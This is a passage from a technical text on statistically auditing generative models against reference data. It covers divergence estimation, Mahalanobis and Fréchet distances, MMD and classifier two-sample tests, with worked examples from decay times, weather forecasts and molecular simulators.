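Often the auditor has only samples from the model, the reference or both. Two sets of samples of a continuous quantity almost never share a value, so the KL divergence between them is infinite, as Heard and Turcotte point out. The usual solution is to divide the range into bins and compare the fraction of samples in each. *Spatiotemporal Energy Consistency Enables Reliable Coarse-Grained Molecular Dynamics from Diffusion Models* (2026) uses the same ranges and bin boundaries for the model and the reference, then computes the JS divergence.

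Binning discards detail, so the divergence between binned distributions can't exceed the true divergence. With two bins, for decays before and after 100 seconds, the KL divergence between the fast-clock model and the law falls from 0.0047 to 0.0026 nats. Narrower bins keep more detail, but each contains fewer samples, so its count is noisier.

Sampling noise raises the estimate even when the model and the reference agree exactly. Random variation makes some bins too full and others too empty, and because a divergence can't be negative, these errors don't cancel. With k bins and n samples, the average estimate for a perfect model is about (k − 1)/(2n). For large samples, 2n times the estimate follows a chi-squared distribution with k − 1 degrees of freedom (Mardia, Jiao and colleagues, 2018, *Concentration Inequalities for the Empirical Distribution of Discrete Distributions*).

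Suppose an auditor sorts 1,000 decay times into 100 bins, each with a probability of 1% under the law. A perfect model's estimated divergence would average about 99/2,000, or 0.05 nats, which is about ten times the true divergence of the fast-clock model. The standard deviation is about 0.007, so repeated audits would give values close to 0.05, and the auditor could mistake this consistency for a sign of a real fault. The fast-clock model would average about 0.054, which is well within the normal range for a perfect model.

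With two bins, the estimated divergence would average 0.0005 nats for a perfect model, with a standard deviation of 0.0007, and about 0.0031 nats for the fast-clock model. At this sample size, two bins separate the models better than 100 do, even though they discard almost half of the true divergence. With a million samples, the bias for 100 bins would be only 0.00005 nats, and they would be the better choice.

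For small deviations, Pearson's chi-squared statistic is approximately 2n times the KL divergence. His value of 43.87 for Weldon's 26,306 throws therefore corresponds to about 0.0008 nats. Fair dice would average about 0.0002 nats with 13 groups. Weldon's dice were very close to fair, and the difference was detectable only because there were so many throws.

When both distributions are estimated from samples, both contribute noise. For two sets of n samples from the same distribution, sorted into k bins, the average JS divergence is about (k − 1)/(4n), or 0.025 nats with 100 bins and 1,000 samples in each set. The square root of that value is about 0.16. An auditor can subtract the expected bias or, more safely, measure the divergence between two independent reference samples.

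### Empty bins

The estimated divergence KL(model ‖ reference) is infinite if any bin contains model samples but no reference samples, even if the reference distribution allows those values and the sample happened to miss them. *Estimation of KL Divergence* (Bu, Zou and colleagues, 2016) analyses a common remedy, adding a small constant c to every reference count. With k bins, a bin that holds N of the n reference samples then gets an estimated probability of (N + c)/(n + kc), which is never zero.

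The choice of c can greatly affect the result. In the three-outcome example, 1,000 samples from each source that matched the true proportions exactly would give reference counts of 500, 500 and 0, and model counts of 400, 400 and 200. The KL divergence with the model first is then 0.88 nats with c = 1 and 1.80 nats with c = 0.01. The true value is infinite, so both figures mostly reflect the constant. The JS divergence needs no such adjustment, because every bin with samples from either source has a positive probability in the mixture.

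More careful smoothing cannot solve this problem in general. Bu and colleagues prove that no estimator works reliably for every pair of distributions unless the ratio of an outcome's probability under the first distribution to its probability under the second is bounded. For example, an outcome that makes up half of a model's outputs might have a reference probability of one in a million or one in a billion. A thousand reference samples would almost certainly not include it in either case, but the two divergences differ by about 3.5 nats. When a physical law gives the reference probabilities directly, the auditor doesn't have to estimate these small numbers.

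### Nearest neighbours and many dimensions

Another approach uses distances between samples instead of bins. Where a distribution is dense, each sample has close neighbours. *A New Estimator of Kullback–Leibler Divergence via Shannon Entropy* (2026) describes the standard estimator, which an auditor can apply with the model first as follows:

1. For each model sample, find the distance ρ to its k-th nearest neighbour among the other model samples (k is now a small number that the auditor chooses, such as 5).
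2. Find the distance ν from the same sample to its k-th nearest neighbour among the reference samples.
3. Average ln(ν/ρ) over all the model samples and multiply by d, the number of dimensions.
4. Add a correction for the sample sizes, approximately ln(n′/(n − 1)) for n model samples and n′ reference samples.

In one dimension, with large samples of equal size, the estimate is ln 2, or about 0.69 nats, if the reference samples are typically twice as far away as the other model samples. *Minimax Optimal Estimation of KL Divergence for Continuous Distributions* (Zhao and Lai, 2020) calls the method simple and effective, and notes an earlier proof that its bias and variance shrink to zero as the samples grow.

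Both methods get much worse as the number of dimensions increases. With ten bins per dimension, two quantities need 100 bins and six need a million. If an auditor sorts 1,000 samples from a perfect model into a million equally probable bins, nearly every sample has a bin to itself, and the estimated KL divergence is about 6.9 nats. Two such sets would share only about one bin, so their JS divergence would be close to the maximum of ln 2 even though they came from the same distribution.

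Nearest-neighbour methods avoid empty bins, but in high dimensions even the nearest sample is usually far away, and the density may change considerably over that distance. For a related estimator of entropy, *Demystifying Fixed k-Nearest Neighbor Information Estimators* (2016) finds a bias that shrinks roughly in proportion to N^(−1/d), where N is the number of samples and d is the number of dimensions. At that rate, halving the bias in ten dimensions takes about a thousand times as many samples. *Robust Model Selection for Discovery of Latent Mechanistic Processes* (2026) states that, in general, the number of samples needed to estimate a density grows exponentially with dimension, and suggests using any known structure in the distribution to reduce the effective number of dimensions. Kernel and classifier tests avoid estimating the densities.

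### Scoring molecular simulators

Researchers who build learned simulators of proteins usually avoid the problem by comparing one quantity at a time. A protein is a chain of amino acids, and its shape depends largely on torsion angles, which measure the twist around particular bonds. Two of these angles, φ (phi) and ψ (psi), vary at most positions along the backbone. The distribution of a single angle, regardless of the values of the others, is a one-dimensional marginal distribution.

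Yu, Huang and Liu (2026), in *Unified Biomolecular Trajectory Generation via Pretrained Variational Bridge*, used this method to compare their model, PVB, with four others on 14 test proteins. The reference for each protein was three conventional 100-nanosecond simulations. They sorted the values of each backbone angle into 50 bins, computed a JS score for each angle and averaged the scores. They did the same for two combinations of coordinates that capture the protein's slowest motions. They also checked whether each structure was valid, meaning that no two of its alpha carbons (one central atom per amino acid) were closer than 3.0 ångströms and no neighbouring pair was more than 4.19 ångströms apart. For comparison, they scored the first 10 nanoseconds of a conventional simulation the same way.

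| Source of structures | Backbone angles (JS score) | Slow motions (JS score) | Valid structures |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 ns of conventional simulation | 0.148 | 0.684 | 92.6% |
| MDGEN | 0.321 | 0.400 | 9.8% |
| PVB | 0.336 | 0.371 | 97.5% |
| UniSim | 0.344 | 0.372 | 10.6% |
| AlphaFlow | 0.439 | 0.570 | 48.5% |
| ITO | 0.560 | 0.400 | 0.1% |

These scores are probably square roots of the Jensen-Shannon divergence. Yu and colleagues computed them with SciPy, whose Jensen-Shannon function returns the square root, and one score elsewhere in their results is 0.792, above the divergence's maximum of 0.693 nats. If the scores are square roots, MDGEN's 0.321 corresponds to a divergence of roughly 0.10 nats.

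MDGEN had the best score of the learned models on backbone angles, but more than 90% of its structures failed the validity check. Twisting a bond doesn't change its length, so comparing torsion angles can't detect a stretched or broken chain. Separate histograms of each angle also can't detect collisions between distant parts of the chain, because those depend on many angles together.

The short conventional simulation scored by far the best on backbone angles and the worst on slow motions. Ten nanoseconds is long enough to capture the fast motion of single angles but not slow shape changes. A good average score across torsion angles therefore doesn't guarantee good coverage of the large shape changes that biologists often care about.

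A JS score is also hard to interpret without knowing what a second reference simulation would score. *EPO* (Sun, Ren and colleagues, 2025) reports this for chains of four amino acids. On backbone angles, a repeat of the 100-nanosecond reference simulation scored 0.103 and the learned model scored 0.125, so most of the model's score reflects disagreement between two conventional simulations. Over all torsion angles, the repeat simulation scored 0.076, the learned model 0.107, and the version it started from 0.109. The model's improvement over that version is too small to mean much, since the scores come from a single run and the remaining gap to the repeat simulation is far larger.

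Scores also depend on the size of the molecule. *Amortized Sampling with Transferable Normalizing Flows* (2025) reports that a network called TarFlow had torsion scores of 0.006 for chains of two amino acids, 0.034 for chains of four and 0.104 for chains of eight. Importance weighting improved the score for chains of four to 0.022 but worsened it for chains of eight to 0.139. A likely reason is that a few large weights dominated the longer chains, which left fewer effective samples and a noisier histogram.

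### What separate marginals leave unchecked

A model can match every marginal distribution and still get the joint distribution wrong. Suppose two angles in a molecule each spend half their time near −60 degrees and half near +60 degrees, and in the reference both always have the same sign. A model that samples each sign independently reproduces both marginals, so the JS divergence averaged over the two marginals is zero. But in half of its molecules the angles have opposite signs, which never happens in the reference. The JS divergence between the joint distributions is 0.216 nats, and the KL divergence with the model as the first argument is infinite.

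In *PHASE*, Angioletti, Nobile and colleagues (2026) built a statistical model of a human cell receptor in which each amino acid is in one of a few local states and interacts directly only with amino acids that come within a chosen distance. They note that a model can match the states of individual amino acids without combining them correctly, so they computed the JS divergence for every pair as well as for each amino acid, including pairs with no direct interaction. With a distance limit of 4 ångströms, the model failed both checks. At 6 ångströms, the divergences were low for individual amino acids and for pairs, and raising the limit to 10 brought little further improvement. The comparison was mainly with the simulation used to fit the model, so it was not an external check.

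Joint histograms also need more samples. *Learning consistent molecular mechanics force fields from first principles* (2026) compares the joint distribution of φ and ψ under a learned force field with the distribution under AMBER99SB-ILDN, a conventional force field, using 5-degree bins for each angle. The JS divergence is 0.082 nats, about half that of an earlier learned force field. The grid has 5,184 bins, compared with 72 for a single angle. If the simulations regularly visited 1,500 of those bins and each supplied 10,000 independent structures, sampling noise alone would contribute almost 0.04 nats. Successive structures in a simulation resemble each other, so there are fewer independent structures than saved ones. A second AMBER simulation would be the best way to measure this noise.

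A model can match the reference on every pair of angles and still get larger combinations wrong. Suppose three angles can each be positive or negative, and the reference contains only the four combinations with an even number of negative angles, all equally likely. The signs of any two angles are then independent, so a model that chooses all three signs at random passes every pairwise check, although half of its outputs are combinations that never occur in the reference. Checking triples takes many more comparisons, since a molecule with 100 angles has 4,950 pairs and 161,700 triples.

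## Mahalanobis distance and other comparisons of mean and covariance

The Mahalanobis distance, which P. C. Mahalanobis published in 1936, gives each output its own score. The KL and JS divergences give one number for the whole output distribution, so they don't show which outputs are wrong. The Mahalanobis distance also accounts for the correlation between every pair of variables without needing a histogram for each pair. It uses only the mean and covariance of the reference, so it can miss faults that leave both unchanged.

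### Scoring a single output

For an output x made up of k variables, the squared distance is

d² = (x − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (x − μ).

Here μ is the list of means of the reference's k variables. Σ is the reference's covariance matrix, a k-by-k table with the variance of each variable on the diagonal and the covariance of each pair elsewhere. With one variable, d is the number of standard deviations between the output and the mean.

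Suppose a learned weather model forecasts the temperature at two neighbouring stations. The auditor subtracts each station's average and divides by its standard deviation, so both variables have a mean of 0 and a variance of 1. In the reference, their correlation is 0.9. The squared Mahalanobis distance is then d² = (x₁² + x₂² − 1.8x₁x₂)/0.19. A day that is 1.5 standard deviations warm at both stations, (1.5, 1.5), has a d² of about 2.4, while a day that is warm at one and equally cold at the other, (1.5, −1.5), has a d² of 45.

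Both days are the same ordinary distance from the mean, 4.5 when squared. But the stations usually warm and cool together, so the reference has a variance of 1.9 along the direction in which both temperatures rise and only 0.1 along the direction in which one rises and the other falls. Dividing 4.5 by these variances gives squared Mahalanobis distances of 2.4 for the first day and 45 for the second. Checking each station separately would not flag the second day, because about 13% of days are at least 1.5 standard deviations from average at any one station.

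### The chi-squared threshold

If the reference is Gaussian, d² is a sum of k squared independent standard normal variables, so it follows the chi-squared distribution with k degrees of freedom. With two variables, the fraction of correct outputs with d² above c is e^(−c/2), which gives a 95% threshold of 5.99. About 31% of correct outputs would have a d² above 2.4, and about two in ten billion would have one above 45. Even a perfect model exceeds the 95% threshold 5% of the time, so in 1,000 forecasts the auditor should expect about 50 above it and look for more than that.

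The threshold can be badly wrong when the reference is not Gaussian. Decay times with a mean of 100 seconds also have a standard deviation of 100 seconds, so d² is ((t − 100)/100)². The 95% threshold for one variable is 3.84, which corresponds to 296 seconds, and 5.2% of correct decay times exceed it, which is close to the intended 5% only by luck. But 1.4% exceed the 99.9% threshold, about fourteen times as many as should. A decay time of zero has a d² of only 1, so short times never exceed either threshold, and a model that always returned zero would pass every time.

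An auditor can avoid the Gaussian assumption by measuring d² for extra reference samples. *Extensible Machine Learning for Encrypted Network Traffic Application Labeling via Uncertainty Quantification* (Jorgensen, Holodnak and colleagues, 2022) does this for a network that classifies internet traffic. The method fits a smooth curve to the distances of held-out examples and scores each new example by the fraction of the area under the curve that lies at greater distances.

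### Hotelling's T² for a batch of outputs

A small bias may be invisible in single outputs but clear in their average. Suppose the weather model is on average 0.1 standard deviations too warm at the first station and 0.1 too cold at the second. Harold Hotelling's T² statistic, from 1931, applies the Mahalanobis formula to the mean x̄ of n outputs:

T² = n (x̄ − μ)ᵀ S⁻¹ (x̄ − μ),

where S is the covariance of those outputs. The factor n reflects the fact that averages of n independent outputs vary much less than single outputs do.

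If the auditor knows Σ and uses it in place of S, the statistic's chi-squared threshold is still 5.99. With 100 independent forecasts, its expected value is 2 for a perfect model and 22 for the biased one. If the model were instead 0.1 too warm at both stations, the expected value would be only 3.1, and raising it to 22 would take 1,900 forecasts. The stations naturally warm together, so an error shared by both is harder to distinguish from chance.

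Using S adds uncertainty, which raises the threshold to about 10.0 with ten outputs and 6.2 with 100. If the auditor has only samples from the reference, a two-sample version compares the two means using their pooled covariance. Both versions depend less on the Gaussian assumption than single-output scores do, because averages of many outputs are usually close to Gaussian. But T² tests only the mean, so a model whose forecasts are far too spread out could still pass.

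### Estimating the covariance from few samples

A covariance matrix for 50 variables has 1,275 separate entries. If there are no more samples than variables, the samples don't vary in some directions, and the matrix has no inverse. With slightly more samples the inverse exists, but it exaggerates distances, because some of the estimated variances are far too small by chance. For 50 Gaussian variables and 100 reference samples, a perfect model's d² averages about 104 instead of 50, well above the 95% threshold of 67.5. With 1,000 samples, it averages about 53.

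One remedy is shrinkage, which mixes the estimated matrix with a simpler one, usually a matrix with equal variances and no correlations. The Ledoit-Wolf method chooses the proportions from the data. *MGSB* (Suleiman, Serpoosh et al., 2026) used it in a system that detects pipeline leaks. Shrinkage makes the distance more stable but less sensitive to outputs that break a strong correlation. In the two-station example, mixing in 10% of the simpler matrix reduces the implausible day's d² from 45 to about 24. *Beyond the Class Subspace* (2026) proves that this loss of sensitivity can make the distance fail for networks trained on a single kind of data, when the features that distinguish an unfamiliar input lie in directions with almost no variance.

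Jorgensen and colleagues used another remedy, the pseudo-inverse, which leaves out the directions in which the reference does not vary. This is risky in physics, where a direction with no variance may reflect an exact law. For example, if the momenta of the particles in every reference collision add up to zero, their sum has no variance. The pseudo-inverse then does not count violations of momentum conservation in generated collisions, so the auditor has to check that law separately.

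### Distributions with the same mean and covariance

An auditor might summarise a batch by averaging d² over all the outputs. If the model has the right mean and its covariance matrix is C, the average is the trace of Σ⁻¹C (the sum of its diagonal entries). When C equals Σ, this product is the identity matrix, so the average is exactly k, whatever the distribution's shape.

The average of d² reveals some faults. If the weather model got each station right but treated the two as independent, the average would be 10.5 instead of 2. But errors in the covariance can also cancel. If a model had half the correct variance in one direction and 1.5 times the correct variance in the other, d² would still average 0.5 + 1.5 = 2.

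A plot of all the d² values shows more than their average does. For example, outputs spread evenly around a circle can have the same mean and covariance as a two-variable Gaussian, but each has a d² of exactly 2, while the Gaussian's values range from near 0 to well above 6. Even this plot can miss a serious fault, as it does for the earlier model that chose the signs of three angles at random. With the signs written as +1 and −1, the model and its reference both have means of 0, variances of 1 and no correlations, so every output has a d² of 3, including the half that never occur in the reference.

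When a distribution has separate peaks, the score can be better for wrong outputs than for correct ones. If an angle in a molecule is always near −60 or +60 degrees, with equal probability, its mean is 0. A model that produced an angle of 0 would get the best possible score for a shape the molecule never takes.

Because d² averages k and is never negative, at most a fraction k/c of correct outputs can have a d² above c, whatever the shape of the distribution. With two variables, no more than 5% can exceed 40. The implausible day in the weather example has a d² of 45, so it fails even this much more lenient test.

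### Distances between a network's internal features

Distances between raw values mean little for photographs and other complicated data, so researchers pass each item through a neural network and use the features, which are the numbers the network computes just before its final answer. They mostly use the Mahalanobis distance to find inputs unlike the training data, but an auditor could score a model's outputs the same way.

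A single Gaussian fits the features poorly when the data contain many kinds of object, so the class-conditional version computes a separate mean for each class, such as each breed of dog, and one shared covariance matrix. The score is the distance to the nearest class mean. *A Simple Fix to Mahalanobis Distance for Improving Near-OOD Detection* (2021) found that this score often fails for out-of-distribution inputs that closely resemble the training data, and introduced the relative Mahalanobis distance. This subtracts the squared distance to a single Gaussian fitted to all the data, which reduces the influence of directions that do not distinguish the classes. In an audit, the subtraction could also hide a fault that lies entirely in those directions.

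In *Mahalanobis++*, Müller and Hein (2025) compared these scores for 44 networks trained to classify ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. They set each threshold to accept 95% of ImageNet pictures, then measured how many pictures from five other collections the detector wrongly accepted. They also tested a normalised version, which rescales every feature vector to the same length.

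| Network | Class-conditional | Normalised | Relative |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-L16 (augreg) | 21.0% | 23.9% | 25.2% |
| SwinV2-B | 41.6% | 26.7% | 36.9% |
| ResNet50 | 49.5% | 52.0% | 62.5% |
| ResNet50 (supcon) | 95.5% | 44.5% | 90.2% |
| Average of all 44 | 42.5% | 34.9% | 41.8% |

Müller and Hein trace the failures to the Gaussian assumption. In the networks that did badly, feature vector lengths varied far more than a Gaussian with a shared covariance would allow. Items with short vectors got low distances even when they were unfamiliar, so the detectors often accepted plain black or single-colour images. Normalising the vectors improved the score for all but three of the networks.

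The relative version did only slightly better than the class-conditional one on average. Janiak, Binkowski and Kajdanowicz (*A Geometry-Based View of Mahalanobis OOD Detection*, 2025) found that it helped most for networks whose developers had not fine-tuned them on ImageNet. They also found that a network's accuracy as a classifier was a poor guide to how well the distance worked. A measure of how the network's features for familiar images cluster was a better guide, and an auditor can compute it without any examples of faults.

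The choice of features can matter more than the choice of distance. In *Out-of-Distribution Detection and Data Drift Monitoring Using Statistical Process Control*, Zamzmi, Nelson and colleagues (2024) tried to separate horizontal CT slices from vertical ones. With features from an autoencoder, a network that learns to compress and reconstruct images without labels, the Mahalanobis distance detected 0.3% of the vertical slices. It detected 97.7% with features from a classifier, but that classifier was trained on labelled examples of both kinds. Their chest X-ray experiment is closer to an audit, in which the faults are unknown beforehand, because the network was trained only to tell healthy chests from abnormal ones. The distance still detected 97.1% of images that weren't chest X-rays.

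In nearly all of this work, μ and Σ are estimated from the training data, so a low distance means only that an item resembles that data. *Uncertainty Quantification for Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models* (2025) describes the same approach for the internal states of language models. Suleiman and colleagues classify pipeline readings as outside the training distribution if their distance is above the median for the training data, but by definition half of the training readings are above it too.

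This arrangement would miss the slow clock's error. If the auditor takes the mean and standard deviation from the laboratory's own records, both are 90 seconds, and the faulty model's d² averages 1, as a correct model's would. If the mean and standard deviation come from other laboratories with accurate clocks, both are 100 seconds. The average d² then falls to 0.82, and the batch statistic for 10,000 outputs is about 100, compared with a threshold of 3.84. To make a feature-based check external, the auditor would pass independent reference samples through the network and compute μ and Σ from those. The result would still depend on which differences the network's features capture.

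### Fréchet distances

A Fréchet distance compares two sets of samples by fitting a Gaussian to each. Lee and Kim (2026), in *What Does Fréchet Distance Measure?*, give the formula for a reference with mean μᵣ and covariance Σᵣ and a model with mean μ_g and covariance Σ_g:

FD = ‖μᵣ − μ_g‖² + Tr(Σᵣ + Σ_g − 2(Σᵣ^½ Σ_g Σᵣ^½)^½).

The first term is the squared distance between the means, and the second measures the difference in covariance (Tr is the trace). The total is the smallest average squared distance that probability must move to turn one Gaussian into the other. In one dimension, it is the squared difference in means plus the squared difference in standard deviations. For the slow-clock model, that is 10² + 10² = 200 square seconds.

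Unlike the Mahalanobis distance, the Fréchet distance doesn't divide by the reference's variance. In the weather example, a bias of 0.1 at each station adds 0.02 to the Fréchet distance, whether the two biases have the same sign or opposite signs. The squared Mahalanobis distance is 19 times as large when the signs are opposite as when they are the same.

The best-known version is the Fréchet Inception distance (FID), which researchers have used to score image generators since 2017. It represents each image by 2,048 features from Inception-v3, a network trained to classify photographs. *A Brief History of Fréchet Distances* (2026) calls it a convenient Gaussian approximation to a more general distance between distributions. *Evaluating Generative Models via One-Dimensional Code Distributions* (2026) points out that real image features are often skewed or have several peaks, and that networks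 trained for recognition learn to ignore differences in texture and sharpness that people notice.

*The Fault in Our Metrics* (Vashist, Santhosh and colleagues, 2026) shows the effect of the Gaussian approximation with two clearly different sets of five points, each set forming a pentagon. The sets have the same mean and covariance, so the Fréchet distance between them is 0. The three-angle model would also score 0.

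FID also depends on the number of samples. Vashist and colleagues scored real ImageNet photographs against the whole training set of 1.2 million, as if they came from a perfect generator. The FID was 4.13 with 10,000 photographs, 1.37 with 30,000, and 0.85 with 50,000. A good measure should give a random sample a score near zero, because the sample represents the whole set. Vashist and colleagues instead take the low scores as a sign that FID is too lenient, since 10,000 photographs are less than 1% of the set. For an auditor, the more useful finding is that the score falls almost in proportion to 1/n, where n is the number of photographs. Extending that trend to an unlimited number of photographs gives an FID of about 0.03.

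Two models' scores are therefore comparable only if they use the same number of samples or a correction of this kind. *MIND* (2026) notes that with 2,048 samples or fewer, the estimated covariance matrix doesn't have full rank, which makes the second term of the formula unreliable. *Sample-Optimal Estimation of the Fréchet Inception Distance* (2026) proves that even when the reference's mean and covariance are known exactly, the number of samples needed for a given accuracy grows at least in proportion to the number of features.

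FID can also get worse as individual images improve. Lee and Kim studied the image generator Stable Diffusion 1.5, which starts from random noise and removes it in steps. Using more steps improved the images according to ImageReward, a learned measure of quality, but raised the FID against COCO, a set of everyday photographs. They divided the FID into contributions from separate directions among the features. At 50 steps, a single direction contributed 24% of the total, and it accounted for two-thirds of the increase between 15 and 50 steps. This direction corresponded mainly to simpler composition, since the generated images had fewer objects and less clutter than the photographs. For an audit, FID is still working as intended here, because the auditor is checking the distribution of images, which moved further from the reference.

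Particle physicists can replace the network's features with quantities they already understand. In *Evaluating generative models in high energy physics*, Kansal, Li and colleagues (2022) introduced the Fréchet physics distance for jets, the sprays of particles that high-energy collisions produce. They describe each jet by 36 quantities calculated from the energies and angles of its particles. To correct for sample size, they compute the distance at several batch sizes and extrapolate to an infinite batch. *CaloChallenge 2022* (2024) applied the same distance to learned simulators of calorimeters, detectors that measure particle energies.

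Kansal and colleagues first tested the general method on two-variable data. It could not distinguish a Gaussian from two mixtures with the same mean and covariance, although the Wasserstein distance, which compares samples directly, could. They then distorted simulated jets in seven ways that resemble common faults in learned models, and the Fréchet distance was the most sensitive measure overall. When they removed the tail of the distribution of jet masses, its score rose 66 standard deviations above the score for undistorted jets, compared with 7 for a measure based on the masses alone. All the distortions shifted, blurred or cut off distributions, which would usually change a mean or a variance, so the jet tests give little evidence of how well the distance detects faults that leave both unchanged.

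The distance also separated two generators, MPGAN and GAPT, whose histograms looked almost the same. MPGAN scored 0.30 × 10⁻³ and GAPT 0.66 × 10⁻³, while a separate set of simulated jets scored 0.08 × 10⁻³. The reference came from the same simulated dataset that trained the generators, so this was not an external check. Physicists could do an external check by calculating the same 36 quantities from measured jets, after correcting for detector effects.

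## Comparing distributions in many dimensions

An auditor who has only samples from a model and a reference can use a kernel test or a classifier test to compare many variables at once. A kernel test measures how similar samples are within each set and between the two sets. In a classifier test, the auditor trains a network to tell the sets apart. Unlike the Fréchet distance, both tests can detect faults that leave every mean and covariance unchanged.

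### Right values in the wrong combinations

A model can match the distribution of each variable and still combine the values wrongly, like the earlier model that chose the signs of two angles independently. An auditor can create this fault on purpose by shuffling the second weather station's temperatures among the days. Each station keeps the same values, but the correlation between the stations falls from 0.9 to about zero.

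In *Comparing Generative Models with the New Physics Learning Machine*, Grossi, Letizia and Torre (2025) used this kind of shuffling to find out which faults different tests can detect. One measure averaged the Kolmogorov-Smirnov distances of the individual variables. On data with 20 correlated variables, it was among the better measures at detecting a shift in the means but could not detect the shuffling.

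### Maximum mean discrepancy

A kernel is a function that scores how similar two outputs are. The Gaussian kernel, k(x, y) = exp(−‖x − y‖²/2σ²), gives 1 for identical outputs and falls towards 0 as they move apart. Gretton, Borgwardt and colleagues (2012), in *A Kernel Two-Sample Test*, based a test on the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD). Its square is

MMD² = E[k(x, x′)] + E[k(y, y′)] − 2E[k(x, y)],

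where x and x′ are independent outputs of the model, y and y′ are independent draws from the reference, and E stands for the average. If the two distributions are the same, the three averages are equal and the MMD is zero. With some kernels it can also be zero for different distributions. As *Maximum Mean Discrepancy with Unequal Sample Sizes via Generalized U-Statistics* (2025) notes, this doesn't happen with characteristic kernels, a class that includes the Gaussian.

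The maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) gets its name from an equivalent definition. It is the largest difference between a function's average over the model's outputs and its average over the reference, among all functions that the kernel allows. For a Gaussian kernel, these are smooth functions of limited size.

Suppose a weather model matches the reference distribution at each of two stations but treats the stations as independent. With σ = 1, the average similarity is 0.3333 between two of the model's forecasts, 0.4167 between two reference days and 0.3494 between a forecast and a reference day. MMD² is therefore about 0.051.

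The width σ sets the scale of the differences that the test detects best. With 1,000 samples from each source and σ = 1, MMD² for this model is about 60 times the standard deviation of the estimates for a perfect model. With σ = 10, the ratio is only 1.4, because nearly every pair of outputs has a similarity close to 1 and the test mostly compares the means, which are equal here. With σ = 0.01, the ratio is 2.5, because nearly every similarity is close to 0 and the estimate depends on very few pairs. Only about 50 of the half a million pairs among the model's 1,000 forecasts lie within 0.02 of each other. For a related test, Badaracco, Benevedes and colleagues (2026) advise in *An end-to-end framework for uncertainty-aware validation of generative models* that the width should not exceed the scale of the faults the auditor wants to detect.

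To estimate the MMD, the auditor averages the similarities over pairs of samples. Every sample has a similarity of 1 with itself, so including these self-pairs raises the averages within each set but not the average between the sets. In the weather example, a perfect model's estimate would then average about 0.0012 instead of 0. Leaving out the self-pairs removes this bias, so the estimate equals the true MMD² on average at any sample size. Individual estimates can be negative, unlike KL divergences estimated from binned samples, which lets overestimates and underestimates cancel. Small samples still give noisier estimates, and large ones are slow to process because doubling the number of samples quadruples the number of pairs.

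Like a divergence, the MMD doesn't show which outputs are wrong, and a fault confined to a small region may barely change it.

### Classifier tests

*Revisiting Classifier Two-Sample Tests* (2016) describes a simple procedure for equal numbers of samples from each source:

1. Label every sample with its source, model or reference.
2. Shuffle the samples and split them into a training set and a test set.
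3. Train a classifier on the training set to predict the labels.
4. Measure its accuracy on the test set.

If the two distributions are the same, the classifier can only guess, and its accuracy should be close to 50%. With 10,000 test samples, the standard deviation of that accuracy is half a percentage point, so an accuracy of 52% would be strong evidence of a difference.

A classifier can also show where the model errs. For each sample x, it outputs C(x), its estimate of the probability that x came from the reference. If p(x) is the reference's density and m(x) is the model's, then the true probability is p(x)/(p(x) + m(x)). For a perfect classifier, C(x) equals this value and 1 − C(x) equals m(x)/(p(x) + m(x)). Dividing the first by the second gives

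w(x) = C(x)/(1 − C(x)) = p(x)/m(x).

This ratio equals the importance weight of a Boltzmann generator, but the auditor estimates it from samples, without knowing either density. A weight of 2 means that the model produces outputs like x half as often as it should, and a weight of 0.5 means twice as often.

For the decay model trained on the slow clock, the exact ratio is w(t) = 0.9e^(t/900), with t in seconds. It is 0.9 for immediate decays, passes 1 at about 95 seconds and reaches 1.57 at 500 seconds. The auditor can see from these weights that the model produces slightly too many short decay times and far too few long ones.

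Diefenbacher and colleagues recommend plotting the weights of all the generated samples. For a good model, the weights form a narrow peak around 1. A long tail of large weights comes from regions where the model generates too few samples, and a tail of very small weights comes from regions where it generates too many. The auditor can then select the samples in a tail and check what they have in common. Diefenbacher and colleagues also suggest computing the weights of reference samples, because the generated samples include nothing from regions that the model misses completely.

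The molecule with two equally probable shapes, A and B, shows why both sets are useful. A model that generates only A gives it twice the correct density, so a good classifier assigns every output a weight of 0.5. The weights would average 1 if the model covered the whole reference, so an average of 0.5 means that half of the reference's probability is missing. Effective sample size does not detect this because the target's unknown constant leaves the overall scale of the weights unknown. The reference samples with shape B show what is missing, since the classifier recognises them easily and gives them very large weights.

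### When the classifier cannot tell the samples apart

Researchers often summarise a classifier's performance with the AUC, the area under the curve of true positive rate against false positive rate. It equals the probability that the classifier gives a random reference sample a higher score than a random model sample. An AUC of 1 means the classifier separates the two perfectly, and 0.5 means it does no better than guessing.

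An AUC near 0.5 may mean that the model is good or that the classifier is weak. A small network, too little training or an unsuitable data format can hide a real fault. The AUC can also be close to 0.5 when the fault is small. For the slow-clock model, even a perfect classifier would reach only 0.526, because the two distributions of decay times overlap so much.

Diefenbacher and colleagues suggest checking the classifier by weighting the generated samples by w(x) and comparing each variable's histogram with the reference. If the histograms don't match, the classifier has not learned the density ratio correctly, but even if they do, it could have missed a wrong correlation. An auditor can also distort some reference samples, for example by shuffling one variable, and see whether the classifier can separate them from untouched ones.

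### The New Physics Learning Machine

The New Physics Learning Machine (NPLM) combines a classifier with a formal likelihood-ratio test. Physicists developed it to search collider data for departures from known physics without specifying in advance what a new particle would look like. Cappelli, Grosso and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Validate Generative Models*, used it to look for faults in learned models instead. When the true distribution supplies the reference, the test works as follows:

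1. Collect a sample from the model and a much larger sample from the reference.
2. Write the model's density as the reference density multiplied by e^(f(x)). The function f is a weighted sum of Gaussian kernels centred on points from the two samples. Where f is 0, the model and the reference agree. Where f is 0.1, the model produces about 10% too many outputs.
3. Train a classifier to separate the samples. Training adjusts the weights in the sum until f(x) approximates ln(m(x)/p(x)), and a penalty on complicated functions limits how closely f can follow random clusters of points.
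4. Compute the statistic t = 2[Σ f(x) − (n/n′) Σ (e^(f(y)) − 1)]. The first sum covers the n model samples and the second covers the n′ reference samples.
5. Replace the model's sample with a fresh reference sample of the same size, train again and recompute t. Many repeats give the null distribution.
6. Find the p-value, which is the probability that a perfect model would give a t at least as large as the observed one.

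The first sum in step 4 is the log-likelihood ratio summed over the model's samples. The second corrects for any change in total probability when f reweights the reference density. If f were exactly right, the second sum would be close to zero and t would average 2n times the KL divergence of the model from the reference.

NPLM computes t on the same samples that trained the classifier, so f always fits some noise and t is well above zero even for a perfect model. In one experiment with four variables, the null values of t followed a chi-squared distribution with about 98 degrees of freedom, so their mean was about 98. The comparison is still fair because every repeat in step 5 trains a new classifier, which fits noise in the same way.

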